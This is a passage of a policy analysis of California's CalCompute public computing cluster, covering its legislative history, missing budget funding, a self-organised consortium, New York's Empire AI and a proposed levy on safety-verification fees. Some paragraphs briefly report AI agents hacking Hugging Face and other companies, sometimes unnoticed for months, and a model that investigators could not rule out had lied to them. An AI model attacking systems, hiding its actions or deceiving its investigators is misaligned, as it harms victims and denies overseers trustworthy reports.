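Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 in April 2024, when the bill still directed the state to create a cluster. In 2025 it told legislators that it opposed SB 53 "based on its recent amendments", which had added the transparency duties. It objected to the definition of catastrophic risk, the size threshold and the paperwork, which it called a heavy burden for startups and smaller companies. The passages that the Assembly committee reprinted do not mention CalCompute. Some of its objections were out of date, including one to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that Wiener had already removed.

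The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if Wiener made certain changes. In July and September 2025, they asked for more trade secret protection and 60 days to correct violations, in addition to their complaint about thresholds based on developer size. They did not ask for any change to CalCompute in the published parts of their letters. If Wiener meant the clause as a concession to these groups, they showed no interest in it.

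Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, had campaigned for federal computing resources for researchers. In the Washington Post article, she warned that the public sector was "significantly lagging in resources and talent" compared with industry. CalCompute drew on a proposal from Stanford, but MultiState reported that Li lobbied against SB 1047. Less than a year later, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted her warning to justify CalCompute.

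Li's position is consistent if she thought the safety duties would do more harm than the cluster would do good. California Compute, a website for the coalition that campaigns to fund CalCompute, lists her among SB 1047's opponents, along with the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and the members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna. The site says opponents argued that the bill was too broad and could stifle open-source AI. That concern matters particularly to universities because few academics can train a large model from scratch, even with help, so many study and adapt models that companies release. Free computing time on a public cluster would be less useful to them if safety rules led companies to release fewer models.

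Li later co-led Newsom's working group, but the group endorsed no bill, so her role is not evidence that she accepted combining public compute with safety duties.

Startup investors were among the loudest opponents of SB 1047, even though the bill promised startups computing through CalCompute, a public cluster. Y Combinator organised its letter against the bill while CalCompute was in it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the bill became the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists. Investors had little reason to accept a definite legal duty in exchange for a cluster that the state might never build, especially if their startups could already pay for computing with venture capital.

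Anthropic received SB 53 more warmly than its predecessor, SB 1047, but not because of CalCompute. In its letter of support, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued SB 1047. It then listed five things that SB 53 would do, all of them about safety, transparency and accountability, and did not include CalCompute.

The clause cannot explain Newsom's change of mind either, because it was in both the bill he vetoed and the one he signed.

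### Testing the coalition explanation

The versions of the two bills differ in their safety duties, but all of those in the table contain the CalCompute clause.

| | Safety duties | Known opposition | Floor votes (for–against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, spring 2025** | Whistleblower protection | None received by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April | Senate 37–0 |
| **SB 53, September 2025** | Whistleblower protection, safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Five groups opposed, four opposed unless amended | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 |
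| **SB 1047, August 2024** | Safety protocols, shutdown capability, audits, ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Trade groups, startup investors, some AI researchers and members of Congress | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 |

Opposition to SB 53 appeared when Wiener added the transparency duties. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate passed the early version on 28 May 2025 with no votes against and three of its 40 members not voting. On 13 September, eight senators voted against the final version. Unless seats changed hands in between, at least five of those eight had voted for the bill in May. They evidently did not object to CalCompute, but including it was not enough to keep their votes.

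The comparison cannot show how many votes CalCompute added, because Wiener never put to a vote a version with the same safety duties and no compute clause. Some legislators may have supported the bills because they could tell voters that they had helped startups and the University of California. Public compute did not prevent opposition, but the margin might have been smaller without it.

The order of events in 2025 also counts against the simplest version of the coalition explanation. If Wiener had wanted CalCompute only to make strict safety duties more acceptable, he would have had little reason to bring it back in February 2025 without them. That bill offered safety advocates only whistleblower protection, and MultiState reported some disappointment among them that it had no reporting or auditing requirements. Wiener added the transparency duties more than four months later.

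But Wiener had signalled from the start that more safety rules might follow. In January 2025 he introduced SB 53 as a short placeholder, which stated an intent to establish safeguards for frontier models and "build state capacity for the use of AI". It mentioned that the later bill might include the findings of Newsom's working group. The group released its final report on 17 June, and Wiener added the transparency duties three weeks later. He was most likely waiting for the report, so he could have planned to combine public compute and safety duties all along.

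CalCompute may also have helped the bill by giving Wiener something worthwhile to move forward while he waited for the report. SB 53 then had only two provisions, both popular, so it passed the Senate easily and was already in the Assembly when the report came out. After the Assembly added the transparency duties, the Senate only had to agree to the changes, and no Senate policy committee held another hearing on the bill. It is unclear whether Wiener planned it this way.

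Wiener included public compute in the September 2023 outline, before companies and investors had a detailed bill to attack, which makes it harder to see CalCompute as a late concession. He could have foreseen their objections, since technology companies often say that regulation will harm innovation, but he did not add the cluster in response to the campaign against SB 1047.

### What the record shows about motive

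There is good evidence that Wiener wanted public compute for its own sake. He proposed it in 2023, kept it through a veto, and brought it back when the bill contained few safety duties. His reasons also stayed fairly consistent. He wanted more people to be able to develop AI and the industry to grow in California. Safety research was part of the original plan, but by the time the bill passed he hardly mentioned it when arguing for public compute.

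The evidence that the clause helped hold the supporters together is weaker but still reasonable. Economic Security California Action wanted CalCompute more than anything else in the bills, while the other co-sponsors cared more about safety. One bill let them campaign together. The guaranteed labour seats may have served a similar purpose for unions. New York handled its safety law and its public cluster separately, so combining the two was not legally or technically necessary.

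The idea that CalCompute was meant to win over opponents has the least evidence behind it. Li, the trade groups and the startup investors did not change their positions, and the sponsors did not publicly offer it to them as a trade. Wiener may still have hoped it would make the bills look friendlier to innovation, as his remark about safety and success suggests. It was a cheap way to do that, because the clause requires no spending until the legislature provides money.

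Some of the sponsors have kept working on CalCompute since the safety duties became law. California Compute lists Encode and the Economic Security Project as partners in the campaign to fund CalCompute. Supporting public compute can no longer help the safety duties pass, so their continued support suggests that they want the cluster itself.

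## Why CalCompute has had no state money

The CalCompute clause in SB 53 takes effect only if California's legislature appropriates money for it, so legislators could pass the bill without deciding to pay for a public cluster. They have since written one full state budget, for 2026–27, which included no money for CalCompute.

California legislators often leave money out of bills like this because of the state's voting rules. Under the state constitution, an ordinary bill or the annual budget needs a simple majority in each house, but a separate bill that spends from the General Fund, the state's main account, generally needs two-thirds. SB 1047 won 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six fewer than two-thirds. SB 53 passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote, but Wiener could not have counted on that when he wrote the clause, and asking for money might have lost him votes.

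### A $2.5 million plan for a cluster of unknown cost

Before a bill with significant costs reaches the floor, an appropriations committee in each house reviews what it would cost the state. The committees put the more expensive bills on a waiting list called the "suspense file" and later decide on all of them together. Both committees put SB 1047 on the suspense file, according to the bill history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

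The Assembly committee released SB 1047 on 15 August 2024 with amendments that made it cheaper for the state. The amendments reduced CalCompute to a plan. They also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and the fees and special fund that would have supported it, as the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. The committee's job is to control costs, so the price of a cluster was probably one reason it scaled back CalCompute.

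SB 53 contained the cheaper version of CalCompute from the start. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill 6–0 on 23 May 2025, when it covered only CalCompute and whistleblowers. The committee held back bills on other subjects at the same hearing (*Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2025).

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations published the main cost estimate in August 2025, based on GovOps's figure of $2.5 million for the consortium's work. That sum covers expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do the research and write the report. It excludes computers and the members' expenses, which the committee put at no more than tens of thousands of dollars. The same $2.5 million would rent 1,000 GPUs for about seven weeks at $2.00 per GPU per hour.

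The estimate is rough. GovOps could not break it down, and the committee's range was wider, from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars. GovOps expected to rely on contract workers because the bill left little time before the deadline of 1 January 2027. If the legislature provided money later and set a new deadline, the agency might be able to use its own staff, and the cost could change.

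The committee gave no figure for the cluster itself. It warned that the University of California could face "unknown but potentially significant" costs if it ran CalCompute, though private donations might offset part of them. SB 53 leaves the consortium to work out the cluster's size and cost, so legislators would have to pay for the consortium's plan before they knew how much the recommended cluster would cost.

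The safety duties also cost the state money, even though companies bear most of the burden. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed on these estimates for the final version of SB 53:

| State body | Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Receiving risk summaries, reviewing incident reports, publishing annual reports | Possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus setup costs |
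| Department of Technology | Advising the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
| Department of Justice | Enforcement and an annual whistleblower report | At least low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires enforcement staff |
| GovOps | The CalCompute consortium and its report | $2.5 million in total |

The legislature made only CalCompute wait for an appropriation, although supervising the safety duties would probably cost more over a few years than planning CalCompute. This does not mean that the supervision could go ahead without money. The Department of Justice had said that it could not carry out an earlier version of the bill, which gave it more to do, without extra funding. If SB 53 had ordered GovOps to run the consortium unconditionally, GovOps might have had a legal duty and no budget for it.

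### CalCompute in the 2025–26 and 2026–27 budgets

California's fiscal year starts on 1 July, and the legislature must pass a budget by mid-June. Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, almost three months into the 2025–26 fiscal year, so legislators wrote that year's budget before there was a CalCompute law to fund. They could have added money later, because SB 53 allows an appropriation in any bill, but they did not. In the spring of 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign group, still reported on its website that "no appropriation has yet been made" (*Primary Documents*).

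Wiener was well placed to ask for money in June 2025 because he chaired the full Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review while SB 53 was moving through the legislature (*Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda*, 2025). He was no longer chair when the first budget after SB 53 came up. John Laird held the position by April 2026 (*Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda*, 2026).

In January 2026, Newsom had to close an estimated shortfall of $2.9 billion in the 2026–27 budget, and his plan still left a deficit for the following year, according to the introduction to the May revision (State of California, 2026). The plan also continued earlier cuts of up to 7.95 percent to state government's running costs. The state expected those cuts to save $1.56 billion in 2026–27. With budgets this tight, an agency would have trouble finding $2.5 million for a new project, and it could not redirect existing money to CalCompute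 because the law requires an appropriation for that purpose.

The state's finances looked better by the May revision, which Newsom published on 14 May. Expected revenues over three years were $16.8 billion higher than in January, according to the California Budget Center's *First Look Understanding the Governor’s 2026-27 May Revision* (2026). But the state was also losing billions in federal funding. CSAC (2026), the association of California's counties, noted that Newsom proposed no significant new ongoing spending apart from payments into reserves, and set aside $9.7 billion to use in 2027–28.

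Daniel Romo, who directs the independent group now writing a CalCompute report, dates the disappointment to the May budget revision. StateScoop, which interviewed Romo for *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), reports that the state's budget "omitted" CalCompute in May. The budget documents are consistent with that, but they give less support to the idea that Newsom had included CalCompute in January and then took it out. On 28 April, before the revision, the Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 (2026) scheduled four GovOps topics: an education programme called the Learning Lab, a new education council, an Office of Civil Rights, and an update on the state's AI pilots and purchasing. CalCompute was not among them. Newsom more likely passed up his last good chance to add the money in May than cut money he had already proposed.

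The state could also have funded CalCompute through the University of California, since SB 53 makes it the preferred home for the cluster. For the final budget, the State of California's *Higher Education* (2026) lists $110.9 million in one-time funding for 21 university programmes. It names six, including $15 million for journalism fellowships, $10 million for a climate research institute and $1.5 million for First Star Academy, but CalCompute is not among them. The chapter does not name the other 15, which share about $50 million, but money for the cluster would have contradicted both Romo's account and that of GovOps, which was still recommending in November 2026 that the state establish CalCompute.

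A shortage of money does not fully explain the omission. The plan would have had a one-time cost of less than 0.03 percent of the $9.7 billion that Newsom set aside, so his reluctance to start new ongoing programmes did not rule it out. In May he also found $10 million for a California Civic Media Program, which appears in the State of California's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026). The final version of that chapter also includes help for small companies through a temporary cut in the annual tax on new businesses, from $800 to $400. The state expects this to save about 250,000 of them a total of $100 million each year.

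The cost of carrying out the plan is a better explanation. A report recommending a large cluster would put pressure on the legislature to buy one, then pay for staff and electricity every year and replace the chips as they age. Sisney (2026) reports in *FYI* that even after the final budget deal, the state expected an operating deficit of $8.4 billion in 2029–30, down from $23 billion in the January forecast. A legislator worried about those later years might refuse to fund even a cheap plan, though that would also mean the cluster was a low priority for them.

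### A consortium formed without the state

Without an appropriation, nobody could appoint the consortium required by the statute. Romo told StateScoop that a community group already working with GovOps decided it had the contacts to form one itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," he said. The group calls itself the 2026 CalCompute Consortium. It includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and the University of Southern California, as well as outside organisations such as Empire AI, New York's public computing project.

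The self-organised consortium shares a website with the nonprofit also called CalCompute, and both describe the same report. On its fundraising page, the nonprofit asks donors for $3,700 for AI language tools to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power for experiments. The total of $13,700 is about half of one percent of GovOps' estimate for the official version. That money pays for tools and not for people's time, so the comparison does not show that GovOps asked for too much.

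The fundraising page is an advocate's account, and some of it overstates the group's position. It describes the nonprofit as having "both the expertise and the mandate" for the job, but SB 53 gives it no mandate. StateScoop also blurs the difference when it describes the mapping work as led by "the state's initiative". The two consortiums differ in these ways:

| | Statutory consortium | 2026 CalCompute Consortium |
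|---|---|---|
| **Appointment** | Secretary of Government Operations, Speaker of the Assembly and Senate Rules Committee | Organised itself |
| **Membership** | 14 seats in four categories, all vacant | Researchers from seven universities, plus outside organisations |
| **Labour seats** | Three | None announced |
| **Legal standing** | Part of GovOps once the legislature provides money | Private group with no powers under SB 53 |
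| **Funding** | State appropriation; GovOps estimated $2.5 million | Has asked donors for $13,700 for tools and computing |

The labour seats are the biggest loss for those who supported SB 53 because of them. Unions could still join the independent group or talk to its researchers, but only if invited.

GovOps' "blessing" does not make up for these differences. Even a formal endorsement could not turn the group into the statutory consortium, because GovOps cannot fill the seats that belong to the legislature's leaders. Romo is the only public source for the blessing, which could be anything from a friendly conversation to a written agreement. In May 2026 the campaigners were still using the UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does* to invite people to apply for nomination to the official seats.

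The independent report follows the outline of the official one. Its first phase covers existing computing resources, costs and funding, the second covers governance and rules for users, and the third covers the workforce and partnerships. Together, the phases match all seven elements that SB 53 requires. The report's questions include how much use a cluster would need before owning it became cheaper than renting, and how to stop people from using public machines to build harmful models. Romo also wants to keep an up-to-date map of which institutions have computing power, which need it and how they could share it, although the statute requires only a single survey.

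Such a map could be useful even if the state never builds a cluster, because universities are already acquiring their own machines. Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reports that some colleges are setting up data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, and that the University of California and the community colleges are discussing whether to expand these projects. The projects might reduce the need for CalCompute or give it machines and staff to build on.

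Legislators should read the group's cost figures with some care. The group wants the state to build CalCompute, and its fundraising page lists creating momentum in the legislature to fund it as a measure of the report's success. This gives the group a reason to choose optimistic assumptions about demand and running costs, though it doesn't make the research wrong. The official consortium would have included members with other interests.

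### Whether the independent report could satisfy SB 53

The group planned to finish its first, second and third phases in September, October and December 2026, and to deliver the final report by 1 January 2027. On 1 December, StateScoop described the report as still in preparation.

*Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in California's register of required reports, lists a CalCompute framework as due from GovOps to the legislature on 1 January 2027. The entry omits the fact that this duty depends on an appropriation. Anyone who checks the register that January could therefore wrongly conclude that GovOps has missed a deadline, or that the independent report has met it.

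Without an appropriation, GovOps has no legal duty to report by 1 January, so the independent group has no duty to fulfil on its behalf. If the legislature provides money later, the duty will take effect, but the report will have to come from the consortium that the section places "within the Government Operations Agency". A report by people whom the three appointing authorities did not choose would not count.

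The state could still use the independent report. The group's fundraising page names GovOps as the recipient in one place and the legislature in another. Once appointed, the official members could check the report's findings and adopt the parts they agreed with, which might save time and some of the $2.5 million. The legislature could also pass a new law to adopt the report as the framework and go straight to building CalCompute. That would be faster, but unions and consumer groups would lose the still-unfilled seats that SB 53 promised them.

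### Symbolic promise or ordinary caution

Critics could reasonably see the clause as merely symbolic. The bill's supporters could talk about a public cluster for startups and researchers, as several did when it passed, while the state promised only to plan one if it later chose to. The legislature did not attach the same condition to other agencies' safety work. In the first budget after SB 53, Newsom and the legislature funded several small projects but not this one.

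The other view is that the condition is normal practice. Legislators often set up a programme in one bill and fund it in another, and California's two-thirds rule gives them a good reason to do so. The clause also has some practical value without funding, because it settles who would design the cluster and what the report must cover, and it requires a public body to own the machines. In a better budget year, legislators could fund the programme without agreeing on all of that again, although they would need to replace the deadline.

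The condition alone is weak evidence of insincerity, because serious and cynical sponsors would both have had reason to include it. Wiener had also been proposing the cluster since 2023. The 2026–27 budget is better evidence, and it suggests CalCompute was a low priority for the people who controlled the money. The plan was cheap, revenues had risen, and Newsom had listed the cluster among the law's achievements only eight months before the May revision.

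GovOps still supports CalCompute. StateScoop reports that the agency's November 2026 recommendations on AI safety call for a publicly owned CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced models. GovOps would fund it with a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay for outside safety assessments, which may mean the agency does not expect much money from the General Fund.

The 2027–28 budget will be a fairer test of the normal-practice view. Newsom's successor will propose it in January 2027, at about the time the independent report is due. The $9.7 billion that Newsom set aside will help, but much of it is meant to keep the budget balanced. The state also owes the University of California, the cluster's preferred host, about $400 million in payments postponed from earlier years, so even the university will have other money to ask for first.

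## Paying for a public cluster through budget grants, donations or a levy on developers

A state can pay for a public cluster from its budget, accept gifts, or charge the companies it regulates. New York has combined state grants with private gifts, and hundreds of researchers have already used the machines. California's GovOps now proposes a levy on AI developers to fund CalCompute. A budget grant can pay for a large cluster, but legislators can cut it in a bad budget year. A gift can buy a machine quickly, but it may not cover the running costs, and it creates a conflict of interest if researchers use the machine to test the donor's models. A levy would give CalCompute its own income, but GovOps wants to add it to fees that do not exist yet.

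### Empire AI in New York

Empire AI is a consortium of public and private universities that share supercomputers at the University at Buffalo. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024 as a $400 million project, with up to $275 million from the state and at least $125 million from the members and private donors. The founding members were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the State University of New York (which includes Buffalo), the City University of New York and the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds scientific research. The project has since grown to $500 million, according to UBNow's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026).

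The consortium is building its computing power in three phases:

| Phase | Opening | Money | Capacity and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 2024 | A Simons Foundation gift made it possible | More than 130 research projects by August 2026 |
| Beta | August 2026 | $40 million | 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models, 40 times its capacity for running them, 8 times its storage |
| Gamma | Expected late summer 2028 | $74.5 million construction project | Building designed for up to 15 megawatts of computing |

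University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) reports that more than 300 projects were waiting for Beta when it opened. The university calls Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country. The figures for Gamma's building come from Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026).

Gamma may be behind schedule. In August 2026 the university expected the building to be complete by the end of 2027, but at the groundbreaking ceremony on 19 November officials said the centre would be operational in late summer 2028. The two dates could mark different stages, since a finished building still needs its computers installed and tested. Either way, researchers will have to wait almost two years for the largest machine.

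Empire AI shows that a state can fund a cluster for several years. Total funding has risen since 2024, and later legislators will find it hard to abandon a half-finished building. But the state has to pay for staff and electricity long after the cluster opens, and it decides whether to do so in each budget.

Budget money also gives elected officials a say in what the cluster is for. In November 2026, Hochul gave Empire AI the new task of supporting a state centre that tests advanced AI models. Private donors have influence too. Tom Secunda, who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, chairs Empire AI's board. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that he also led the donors who gave $30 million to the testing centre. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a gift from OpenAI or Google would create, because Bloomberg's main business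 is not selling frontier models.

### What New York shows about combining safety and computing

New York passed its frontier safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, separately from Empire AI. Hochul signed it in December 2025, about a year after Alpha started running. The law resembles SB 53. From January 2027, large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks, and frontier developers must publish information about their models and report critical incidents within 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the RAISE Act with the California and Illinois laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

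New York has a safety law and a working public cluster, which it set up separately. California put both in one law, but its cluster is still an unfunded plan.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed Empire AI and kept promoting it, while CalCompute began with a state senator, Scott Wiener. Empire AI also had universities and a foundation ready to contribute from the start, and Hochul proposed it before New York had a frontier safety law to debate. Any of these differences could explain why Empire AI exists and CalCompute does not, so the comparison does not show that combining CalCompute with safety duties in one bill hurt it. In a separate bill, CalCompute would still have needed an appropriation, and it might have lost the supporters who were drawn by the safety duties.

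New York has since connected its cluster to AI safety work, though no single law covers both. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, will bring together more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their home institutions and use Empire AI. They will test the most advanced models and develop tools and standards for assessing them. Hochul said that the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". At the state's request, the centre will also work with the office registering developers under the RAISE Act. Besides the $30 million in gifts, the centre has an initial $25 million from SUNY for research, and state money for operations and equipment, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

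California could copy this arrangement, but it would have to build the cluster first.

### Gifts from AI and chip companies

A university-run CalCompute could accept private gifts of any size from anyone. Who gives matters more than how much, because a chip manufacturer or an AI developer has a business interest in what happens on the cluster, whereas a foundation like Simons sells neither chips nor AI models.

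If Nvidia donated chips, for example, students and researchers would learn to use its software, and the university would be more likely to buy Nvidia chips when the first ones wore out. The donation might not change much beyond who paid for the first machine, because Nvidia dominates the market and Empire AI Beta uses its hardware.

A donation from a frontier developer is riskier because the university's researchers might use the cluster to look for faults in that developer's models. Even if the company never interfered, researchers might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, or might test a different company's model, if the university hoped for another donation when the machines needed replacing.

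OpenAI has already supplied the computing for an investigation into its own AI agents. The agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated. The investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages involving about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

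Outsiders have less reason to trust an investigation when the company being investigated can decide whether to pay for the next one. METR's use of free credits from OpenAI does not show that OpenAI influenced the findings, and without the credits METR might have done a smaller investigation or none.

Donated credits would also fail to meet SB 53's requirement for a fully owned and hosted platform, although companies already contribute to NAIRR. Donated machines could meet the requirement, but the university would have to pay to run them. If a company gave CalCompute a $40 million machine like Beta, and staff, electricity and repairs cost $4 million a year, the university would need another $20 million over five years. A donor could promise to cover that as well, but a company under financial pressure might not renew the promise.

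The legislature could reduce these risks by capping the share of CalCompute's money that comes from companies regulated by SB 53, publishing every gift, and keeping donors out of decisions about who uses the cluster. SB 53's CalCompute section requires none of these measures. Campaigners for CalCompute would have their own reason to be wary of gifts from these companies. In its appeal for donations, the nonprofit CalCompute complains that large AI companies increasingly own both the hardware and the models that handle people's sensitive data.

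### SB 813 and the report behind the levy

The idea of a levy grew out of California's plans for outside safety testing. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. It requires GovOps to certify independent verification organizations by 1 January 2028. These are outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI systems for safety risks and recommend fixes. A general duty for frontier developers to hire one would need further legislation.

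On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order to speed this up, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gives GovOps until 1 May 2027 to publish the application rules for verification organizations. It also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and named four ideas to examine:

- requiring large frontier developers to host verification organizations in their laboratories for regular audits
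- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- expanding the incidents that developers must report to cover more cases in which they lose control of a model

Two of these ideas are close to the annual audits and shutdown capability in SB 1047. Newsom was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In the order, he said the matter was urgent because AI agents had hacked other companies, sometimes without anyone noticing for months.

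GovOps published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on the day of the deadline. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised the agency as outside experts. The report's main recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are that the state should set minimum safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

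CalCompute is not among the four ideas in Newsom's order or the main recommendations in his announcement. GovOps added it, along with the surcharge on the fees that developers pay to verification organizations. Fox-Sowell (2026) writes in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources*, an article for StateScoop, that independent researchers could use the cluster to test advanced systems, check whether safety measures work and look for security risks.

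### Testing advanced models on public machines

The proposal brings CalCompute back towards the safety research that Wiener's office emphasised in 2023. It also fits SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, which Ziosi and colleagues explain relies on government bodies to verify companies' claims.

A public cluster would help with some tests more than others. Researchers can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has released, and run it on CalCompute without needing the developer's permission. They can retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, or run thousands of attempts to make it misbehave. They could also use the cluster to develop new tests and to analyse the results with a model that the company under examination did not build. METR's investigators might have used such a model to review the 70,000 messages a second time.

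Closed models are harder to test this way. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so outside researchers normally send questions to the company's servers and study the answers. The model then runs on the company's chips, even if the researchers have their own. A developer could copy a model to CalCompute for deeper testing, but the university would have to protect it from theft, and the developer might reasonably refuse that risk.

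A test can also be independent without public machines. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits. The test ran inside a secure enclave at Google, a sealed computing environment that hid the model from AVERI and the test questions from Google. Both could check the code before the encrypted model and questions went in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. The test shows that secure access can matter more than who owns the chips, though CalCompute might host such enclaves one day.

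The case for using CalCompute is therefore strongest for testing open-weight models, developing tests and analysing evidence. To inspect the most advanced closed models, researchers would also need a law giving them access. The embedded verification organizations that Newsom asked GovOps to consider would have that access, but they would probably do much of their work on the developers' own machines.

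Daniel Romo, who directs the independent group writing a CalCompute report, supports the GovOps recommendations but told StateScoop that safety testing is "such a small aspect" of what communities need. He wants universities, nonprofits and community organisations to use the cluster for their own projects. Those groups could get less time on it if developers paid for CalCompute through a charge on safety assessments, because developers and testers could then argue that testing should come first.

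### How high the surcharge would have to be

The rate depends on two totals:

surcharge rate = yearly cost of the cluster ÷ total verification fees per year

If the cluster costs $10 million a year and developers pay $100 million in fees, the rate is 10 percent. Neither total is known. GovOps has not certified any verification organizations, and nobody has decided how large CalCompute should be. Three assumptions give a rough idea:

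- **Cost of the cluster.** A small cluster costs $12 million a year. This is the price of a $40 million machine like Beta spread over five years, plus $4 million a year for staff, electricity and repairs. A large one costs $50 million a year, which is Empire AI's $500 million spread over ten years.
- **Number of developers.** Eight companies pay for verification each year.
- **Fee per developer.** Each company pays $1 million for a basic yearly audit, $5 million for a team of about ten evaluators who work in its laboratory all year, or $20 million for a much larger programme of testing.

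| | $1 million per developer ($8 million in total) | $5 million per developer ($40 million in total) | $20 million per developer ($160 million in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small cluster, $12 million a year** | 150% | 30% | 7.5% |
| **Large cluster, $50 million a year** | 625% | 125% | 31% |

At a surcharge rate above 100 percent, developers would pay more for the cluster than for the safety assessments, and it would be odd to call the charge a surcharge. Basic audits would require a rate above 100 percent even for the small cluster. With embedded teams, the rate would be 30 percent for the small cluster, which is high but conceivable, and 125 percent for the large one. Keeping the rate at 20 percent would require total assessment fees of $60 million a year for the small cluster or $250 million for the large one, or $7.5 million and about $31 million per developer, respectively.

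METR's investigation is one of the few clues to what verification might cost. It used $400,000 in credits in six days, not counting the investigators' time. A few such investigations a year and a permanent team could raise a developer's fee above $5 million. But fees would reach $31 million per developer only with far more testing than anyone has described publicly.

The levy could therefore pay for a modest testing cluster if the legislature made thorough verification mandatory. It is unlikely to pay for a cluster as large as Empire AI without budget grants or donations.

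### Unsteady revenue and higher compliance costs

A cluster costs nearly the same however much it is used, but levy revenue would rise and fall with the amount of verification. If two of the eight developers merged with rivals or stopped training frontier models, total fees at $5 million per developer would fall from $40 million to $30 million. The levy rate needed to fund the small cluster would then rise from 30 to 40 percent. Mandatory yearly verification by embedded teams would provide steadier income than occasional audits would, and GovOps could keep a reserve for years when revenue falls short.

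If verification organizations found cheaper ways to test models, their fees would fall, and so would CalCompute's budget. Developers might also give verifiers free computing instead of money. OpenAI's $400,000 in credits for METR was not a fee, so a surcharge on fees would have raised nothing from it unless the law counted such gifts. GovOps, which certifies the verification organizations and would house the consortium that plans CalCompute, would also have a financial reason to favour more expensive audits.

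A surcharge also raises the price of the safety work the state wants developers to buy. At 30 percent, each extra $1 million of testing costs a developer $1.3 million. Developers that can choose how much testing to buy will probably buy less. Minimum standards could prevent this for required tests, but not for voluntary ones.

If fees did not grow with company size, a levy meant to widen access to computing would further entrench large companies. A 30 percent surcharge on a $5 million fee is $1.5 million, or 0.3 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

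The problem could be worse for well-funded newcomers. AVERI welcomed a proposal in the report to treat a company as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily in AI research and development, even if it has little revenue. This would spread the cost across more companies and close a gap in the safety rules, but it would also charge companies that have barely started selling anything. The legislature could set the rate according to revenue, or exempt companies whose revenue is below a certain level.

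A charge on developers' total compute spending would avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A 0.1 percent charge on that quarter's spending would raise about $10 million, most of a small cluster's yearly cost. The charge would not make audits more expensive, and it would fall most heavily on the companies with the most computing power. But it would be harder to present as part of the cost of safety testing, and legislators would have to call it a tax.

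Even GovOps's surcharge might legally be a tax. Under Proposition 26, a 2010 amendment to the state constitution, most state charges count as taxes and need a two-thirds vote in each house. The amendment exempts charges for the reasonable cost of regulation, including audits and inspections. That exemption might cover a surcharge that paid only for safety testing, but probably not one that also paid for startups' computing and unrelated university research.

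A levy would not necessarily free CalCompute from the budget process either. An amended version of SB 1047 would have let the proposed Frontier Model Division charge fees to support its work. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the fees would have gone into a special fund, which the division could have spent only after the Legislature appropriated the money. If lawmakers designed the levy the same way, they would still vote each year on whether CalCompute got the money.

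### What Becerra and the new Legislature have to decide

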